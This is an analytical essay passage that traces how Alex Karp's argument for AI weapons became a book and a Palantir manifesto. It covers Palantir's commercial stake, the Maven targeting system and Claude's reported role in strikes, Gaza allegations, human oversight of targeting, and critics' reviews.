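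Andreessen Horowitz makes money from military technology. Its investments include the drone maker Skydio and Shield AI, which builds autonomous military systems, according to StationLM's *The a16z Show*, a summary of the firm's podcast. It has also backed Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Torenberg's essay mentions none of these companies, although the disclaimer below it links to a list of the firm's investments.

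### Palantir's stake

The day after Karp's essay appeared, Meyer told Fortune's readers to "beware the power of self-interest" in people who call for closer links between the military and technology companies. He made the same point about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who opposed a pause in AI development and whose venture firm had invested in a military AI company. Based on the government share of revenue in its annual report, Palantir received about $2.4 billion from government customers in 2025, roughly double the 2023 amount. Those customers include civilian agencies and allied states.

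Karp acknowledges that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and that its customers use its software for target selection. He leaves out that Palantir took over work Google gave up when it withdrew from Project Maven, as Meyer points out. Google's withdrawal, one of Karp's two examples of engineers failing their country, was therefore also a business opportunity for his company.

Palantir's interest doesn't make Karp's argument false, and some of what he has argued for could have hurt the company. If Google's engineers had done what he wanted, Palantir would have had a formidable competitor. In 2026 Palantir stood to lose one of the best models it used if the Pentagon banned Claude, and Karp still said that the Pentagon should have wide latitude. But siding with its largest customer could still earn Palantir more in the long run than keeping one supplier.

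Palantir's interest matters most where readers have to take Karp's word. Anyone can check his reading of Schelling, but few can check what China's army is building or how well Palantir's software works in battle. Karp also says that Palantir's interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". That may be true when the military needs better software, but it is less likely when the question is whether an arms agreement would make the country safer, because an agreement could shrink Palantir's market.

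Meyer also had an objection unrelated to motives. Foreign customers already worried that American intelligence could demand their data from American companies. With closer ties to the Pentagon, those companies could lose business abroad whenever allies lose trust in Washington, which would reduce the American influence that doesn't depend on force.

### The Maven Smart System at war

Project Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It collects satellite pictures, drone video and other reports, and image-recognition software marks things that might be vehicles, launchers or buildings of interest. An officer can propose a marked object on the map as a target. The system then helps staff match it with a weapon and send it for approval. Language models came later. Palantir used Claude to build some of the system's workflows, two people familiar with the matter told Jeans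 and Stone of Reuters, and Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) says Claude analysed the data Maven had gathered.

American forces used Maven to help find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, when they hit more than 85 targets in one night. Fortune (2026) reported that they were using Claude in the war with Iran in March 2026, a week after Trump had ordered agencies to drop it. According to Gioino, the Pentagon confirmed that Claude had been key to preparing the first strikes. Also in March 2026, the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt.

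The best public figures on speed and accuracy come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven for years. Researchers at the Georgetown centre reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One targeting officer told Bloomberg that year that he could sign off on 80 targets in an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. The corps's analysts recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than half as often in snow. These figures are more than two years old, and image recognition has surely improved since. They also come from exercises, so they don't measure how often Maven was wrong in Iran.

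### Gaza

William Hartung, whose doubts about wonder weapons came up earlier, and Janet Abou-Elias, a fellow researcher at the Quincy Institute, accuse Palantir of helping Israel bomb Gaza faster. Their *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) also says that Palantir's technology had a part in tens of thousands of deaths, there and elsewhere. More than 70,000 Palestinians died in the war, a figure they say Israel's government now accepts.

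WIRED's *Alex Karp Goes to War* (2025) states that Palantir worked for the Israeli military during the campaign. In January 2024, the company agreed with Israel's defence ministry to support "war-related missions". Karp held a board meeting in Tel Aviv and said the company's work in the region had "never been more vital". Some employees quit over his support for Israel, according to Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*.

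The claim that Palantir's software made the bombing faster, or helped to kill any particular number of people, remains an allegation. Abou-Elias and Hartung do not identify a strike that the software helped to plan. Palantir has denied any involvement in Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that journalists have linked to the selection of targets in Gaza. It says it is proud to support Israel's defence in other ways, but has not described them in detail. When a protester told Karp in 2025 that his technology killed Palestinians, he answered, "Mostly terrorists, that's true." That is hard to read as a denial that the software plays a part in killing, but he did not say how many of the dead were civilians or what Palantir's part was.

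### Are humans in control?

Karp made it a condition that people stay in charge of the machine. The US military says humans made the final decisions in Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Maven as American forces use it is not an autonomous weapon, and it meets Karp's condition in the most basic sense.

The person approving a strike may not have time to catch the software's mistakes. At 80 targets an hour, each one gets 45 seconds, compared with two minutes at 30 an hour. Forty-five seconds may be enough for a tank in an open field that other officers will check again before anyone fires, but it is not enough to find out who is living in a house. A commander can use the time Maven saves to examine each target longer or to attack more of them, and the software doesn't determine which.

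The rules also leave much open. The Pentagon directive in force when Karp wrote required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve every attack. Anthropic had tried to put a firmer limit in its contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". How much a human must decide now depends mainly on the law and on the Pentagon's own policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite.

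## How did the essay become a book and a company manifesto?

At Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI and national security on December 6, 2023, Karp presented a budget figure and legal proposals that were not in his essay. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Karp (2023) pointed out that only $1.8 billion of the Pentagon's $842 billion budget request for 2024, or about 0.2%, was for AI. He asked Congress to raise the share to 1%, or $8.42 billion.

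He also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys software. He argued that when a purchase is mainly for AI software and a commercial product exists, Congress should require the department to buy that product from a company that specialises in software. The rule could save money, since the government often pays contractors to write programs it could have bought. It would also favour Palantir over older arms manufacturers. Karp cited the existing law on commercial purchases, which Palantir had used to win a lawsuit against the Army in 2016. He also suggested that established companies help start-ups get through the government's slow security accreditation, a service that Palantir sells.

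Karp is more specific about rivals and safety in the statement than in the essay. He names China and Russia, but still cites none of their programmes. He asks for human oversight of military AI and says that better information could help officers spare civilians and investigate possible war crimes. He writes that a pause would be unwise and impossible.

Karp changes the argument in one sentence, writing that "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries" the country should seize its lead, because AI would make its forces more effective anyway. In the earlier two-country example, this amounts to saying that America would benefit from building even if its rival did not, so the rival's restraint would give America no reason to hold back. This is hard to reconcile with the position he gave Mathews in 2026, which depended on what rivals do.

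### Old sentences in new texts

Karp wrote the next version with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, and it appeared in the Washington Post on June 25, 2024. It was read and discussed on the podcast The AI Daily Brief, and OODA Loop reprinted its opening. The 2023 essay described Oppenheimer coming to feel that physicists had "known sin", while the 2024 article shows him in the New Mexico desert on the morning of the first test, wondering whether the bomb might bring lasting peace. Karp and Zamiska connect this hope with Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, who thought that only "terror" would ever stop nations from starting wars. Deterrence, which got a single sentence in 2023, had moved to the front of the argument. Nobel's example fits this argument poorly, because high explosives did not prevent the First World War, which began 18 years after his death.

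"The Technological Republic" followed on February 18, 2025, and soon reached the top of the New York Times bestseller list, according to Stanford Law School's *In Print*. Parts of it repeat the essay almost word for word. The excerpt that Semafor printed includes the essay's "We must not grow complacent" and the closing sentence about "the preconditions for a durable peace". Like the essay, the book quotes Schelling, and it also uses his line about the power to hurt as one of its two epigraphs. Hollis Robbins's *The Technological Republic (Review)* describes a second chapter on the rise of AI and the fear that it will doom the world, and a third that quotes Schelling and recalls Einstein's dealings with Roosevelt. She thinks the third chapter's seven pages are too few for the question of when violence is justified.

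In 2023 Karp described advanced AI as something "which some argue may threaten or someday supersede humanity". The later version of the sentence, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025), omits "some argue". Karp and Zamiska now present the danger as their own view, but they still reject a pause.

### A new Manhattan Project

Karp and Zamiska divide *The Technological Republic* into four parts. In the first, "The Software Century", they argue that America's best programmers have lost any sense of national purpose, and that the Pentagon must learn to design, build and buy AI weapons. The second is a cultural history of how the programmers lost that purpose. The third describes how Palantir runs itself, with lessons from honeybee swarms, improvised theatre and psychological experiments on conformity. The last, "Rebuilding the Technological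 Republic", covers remedies.

The boldest proposal is in an excerpt adapted for The Free Press, an online newspaper, where Karp and Zamiska write that America and its allies should "without delay" launch a new Manhattan Project to produce AI, because "the atomic age is now coming to a close". They predict that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software, and that swarms of drones will soon find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. They call such software the deterrent of this century, as the atomic bomb was the deterrent of the last.

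The excerpt repeats Karp's complaint about the $1.8 billion, this time comparing it with a proposed defence budget of $886 billion. That larger total includes military spending outside the Pentagon, such as the Energy Department's work on nuclear warheads, and the share is still 0.2%. Such a small share need not mean neglect, because software costs less than ships and the $1.8 billion left out related work. The news story linked as the source for the figure put the request at more than $3 billion, because it also counted a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services.

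In the excerpt, Karp and Zamiska don't set a budget for the new project, say who would run it, or define what it would have to deliver to be finished. The original Manhattan Project had one product, and the government owned the factories. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. Karp had asked the Senate for a quite different arrangement, in which the government buys finished products from software companies at commercial prices. "Manhattan Project" is a misleading name for that arrangement, though it may well be the better way to get good software.

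Nuclear weapons deter attacks by threatening punishment. Drone swarms could also deter them, but they are better suited to what strategists call deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack would fail. A Chinese admiral who expected thousands of cheap drones to sink an invasion fleet might never send it to Taiwan. This is a good reason to build drones, and it doesn't require threatening civilians. But it doesn't show that the atomic age is ending, because a government that lost its fleet would still have its nuclear missiles. And if swarms are as cheap as Karp and Zamiska expect, America's rivals can afford them too.

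### Why did the engineers turn away?

The book's first chapter gives examples of state support that the essay left out. From the 1940s, the federal government paid for research that led to new drugs, rockets, satellites and the forerunners of AI. One company built equipment for the CIA's spy satellites, and its semiconductor division helped make the first personal computers possible. For a time after World War II, all the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in the heart of what became Silicon Valley.

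This history makes the debt more concrete, but Simmons's objection about repayment still applies. Karp and Zamiska emphasize Roosevelt's November 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office. Roosevelt wanted to use the lessons of military science "in times of peace", for purposes including public health and national welfare, so an engineer who left a weapons laboratory to work on vaccines would have been doing what he asked.

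Karp and Zamiska blame the engineers' withdrawal mainly on culture. They write that today's programmers have never known a war or a serious social upheaval, and that many have never met anyone who served in the military. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics attacked the idea of an American or Western identity. Karp and Zamiska think the attack on old privileges "was rightly begun", but that nobody put a new common identity in place of the old one, so the market filled the gap. In their account, educated people came to know what they opposed but not what they supported.

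Incentives are a simpler explanation, and Karp and Zamiska mention some of them themselves. Government agencies were so badly run that new companies could hardly get work from them, while advertising and shopping made people rich. The companies changed course when those incentives changed. OpenAI and Google dropped their bans on military work within about a year of each other, and The American Conservative cites a Financial Times estimate that the value of venture capital deals in defence had grown 18-fold in a decade. If the cause were a loss of belief going back to the 1960s, it should not have worn off so quickly. The book's explanation may still be right about some of the employees who protested, since they did not decide where to invest.

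The American Conservative's reviewer cites the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as another reason for distrust. America lost thousands of lives and spent trillions of dollars on aims the reviewer calls fantastical, and a person who remembers this can refuse to build weapons and still believe in something. According to the reviewer, Karp and Zamiska never reckon with these failures and treat scepticism about American power as a kind of nihilism.

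In the Semafor excerpt, Karp and Zamiska also accuse programmers of declining to ask "what ought to be built and for what purpose". The charge is fair to someone who has never thought about the effects of a social media app, but it fits poorly with the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, who had asked exactly that question and reached an answer Karp dislikes. The book is more careful about the Microsoft protest than the essay was. Karp and Zamiska now acknowledge that the company "stood firm", though they argue that technology executives still face the threat of protest.

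### What reviewers argued

*Deprograming Patriotism*, Quillette's review of the book, finds its case for renewed loyalty compelling, and original in combining an attack on unrestrained markets with a defence of the American system. The review draws on Peter Thiel's complaint in 2019 that Google had left Project Maven but had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing, where the ruling party expects civilian research to serve the army. The complaint does show that turning down the Pentagon doesn't make a global company neutral, since it may still be helping another army. But Google could have answered it by closing the Beijing laboratory, without building any weapons.

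The New Yorker's reviewer was less enthusiastic, but found the book's account of how Silicon Valley failed the nation "more cogent and original" than the idea that the nation had failed Silicon Valley. Penguin uses that part of the review to advertise the book.

John Ganz, who reviewed the book for Bloomberg, described Karp and Zamiska's republic in his newsletter, Unpopular Front, as a "merger or acquisition" of the American government by Silicon Valley, with engineers in charge and little public oversight. He expected companies like Palantir to take over the work that federal agencies could no longer do after Elon Musk's cost-cutting. Karp and Zamiska do call for a "union of the state and the software industry", but they describe it as an exchange in which engineers help the state and officials learn from how engineers work. Karp's Senate statement is better evidence for the commercial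 part of Ganz's charge, because in it he asks Congress to write a preference for companies like his into law.

The American Conservative's reviewer, who shares much of the book's outlook, thought its programme was already under way. The Pentagon was speeding up its purchases, and in January 2025 the White House had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres that would cost more than ten times as much as the Manhattan Project did in today's money. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since private companies planned to build the data centres mostly for commercial AI. The reviewer is more convincing on the book's treatment of rivals. Karp and Zamiska refer repeatedly to unnamed adversaries but spend less than a page on what kind of threat China poses, so the book did little to support what the essay assumes about rivals, which is its weakest premise.

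Several critics complained that Karp and Zamiska demand a "national project" without saying what it is. Barthold (2025), in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future*, lists their phrases for it, such as "collective identity and purpose", and finds no explanation of how to achieve any of them. The American Conservative's reviewer also says the project needs defining and notes that even the term "technological republic" gets little explanation. Karp and Zamiska could reply that they promised only "the beginnings of an articulation", and that a weapons supplier should not dictate a nation's purpose.

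But the purpose matters to anyone Karp and Zamiska ask to build weapons, because engineers have no say over whom a later president will attack. The two dated their preface November 2024, and a second article in Quillette (2025) says they first conceived the book as a warning to the Biden administration. Ten days after the book came out, Donald Trump and JD Vance berated Ukraine's president in the Oval Office. Barthold saw this as a sign that the united West the book sets out to defend could no longer be taken for granted.

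### The 22 points

On April 18, 2026, Palantir's corporate account posted a summary of the book on X. Karp had signed the essay as his own opinion, but the company issued this summary in its own name. The post opened with "Because we get asked a lot" and listed 22 numbered points (Naked Capitalism, 2026). It had 32 million views within four days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

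Palantir wrote, "The question is not whether AI weapons will be built ..." The table compares this and other lines with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Essay, 2023 | Book and its excerpts, 2025 | Post, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a choice? | "we will again have to choose whether to proceed" | The question "is not whether" such weapons will be built | "The question is not whether AI weapons will be built" |
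| Rivals | "They will proceed" | They will proceed "whether or not we do" | They "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" |
| Nuclear weapons | AI is "equally significant" | "The atomic age is now coming to a close" | "The atomic age is ending" |
| What engineers owe | A debt, "even if it remains unpaid" | An "affirmative obligation" to help defend the nation | A "moral debt" and an "affirmative obligation" |

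The essay's sentence about hard power and software is also unchanged, as Newswav shows. The biggest change is in the first row. In 2023 Karp presented AI as a decision that America still had to make, and argued for going ahead. By 2026 Palantir had left the decision out. If someone is certain to build the weapons, the only question is who, and few Americans would want it to be China. But Palantir's wording assumes that the weapons are inevitable, and that claim needs evidence.

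Palantir also narrowed the duty that the book gives engineers, which is to help defend the nation and to help work out what it values and stands for. The first of the 22 points keeps only the defence and omits the part that might have answered Barthold.

Other points, on subjects from religion to the merits of different cultures, drew more anger than the ones on weapons. The call for universal national service is also relevant to weapons. Palantir suggested that America should fight its next war only if "everyone shares in the risk and the cost" (Fortune, 2026). Conscription can restrain a government because voters don't want to lose their children. Drone swarms would weaken that restraint by putting fewer of a country's own soldiers in danger.

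Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, called the post "technofascism". In *Palantir's social media manifesto is a blueprint for technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) accepts that companies may take part in politics, but objects that Palantir, which voters cannot remove, is promoting a society organised around the surveillance and targeting systems it sells. He compares the company's answer to global disorder with that of Thomas Hobbes, who thought people needed an absolute ruler to keep the peace. He also fears that software built for speed will treat debate and dissent as faults to remove.

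The points on weapons, taken alone, don't justify the word "fascism." Democracies have drafted soldiers and worked closely with arms manufacturers, as the United States did for much of the Cold War. Coeckelbergh also says that Palantir embraces permanent warfare, but the company presents its weapons as a way to prevent war, and DW's *Palantir* (2026) notes that one of the points asks people to pause before celebrating an enemy's defeat. Coeckelbergh's worry about speed is better founded. An officer with 45 seconds to approve a target has little time to deliberate, and Karp has dismissed debates about military AI as "theatrical" since 2023. DW also quotes the political scientist Cas Mudde, who urged Europe to stop doing business with Palantir. Meyer had warned of this kind of lost foreign trade the day after the essay appeared.

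Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, thinks the explanation is money. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026) calls the book a recruitment brochure and reads the post as a bid to become the leading weapons manufacturer of the century. He asks which enemies and which values Palantir means. He also sees the post as a signal of loyalty to the Trump administration, a month after Anthropic had shown what happens to a contractor that resists. That may explain the timing but not the argument, which Karp was already making under Biden. That summer, Palantir published another numbered list, which told institutions to own their data and AI models instead of depending on the laboratories. In *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, Constantin (2026) observed that this principle also helps sell Palantir.

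Karp and Zamiska had defended this kind of intervention in the book's preface. They wrote that people who build technology that will shape everyone's lives "have a responsibility to expose and defend their views". The argument has some merit, because if Palantir kept quiet, it would have much the same influence over how armies choose targets, and the public would know less about what its leaders want.

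Quiroz-Gutierrez thought the point about AI weapons was aimed at employees who resist such work, some of whom are Palantir's own. In 2025, thirteen former staff members had criticised the company's work for the Trump administration in an open letter. A week after the post, Fortune (2026) described a WIRED report on a widening divide inside the company. After federal immigration agents shot and killed a nurse in Minneapolis, one employee had written to colleagues, "We need an understanding of our involvement here." That dispute was about immigration, not AI weapons, but these engineers had chosen to work for Palantir, so reluctance to serve the state can hardly explain their questions.
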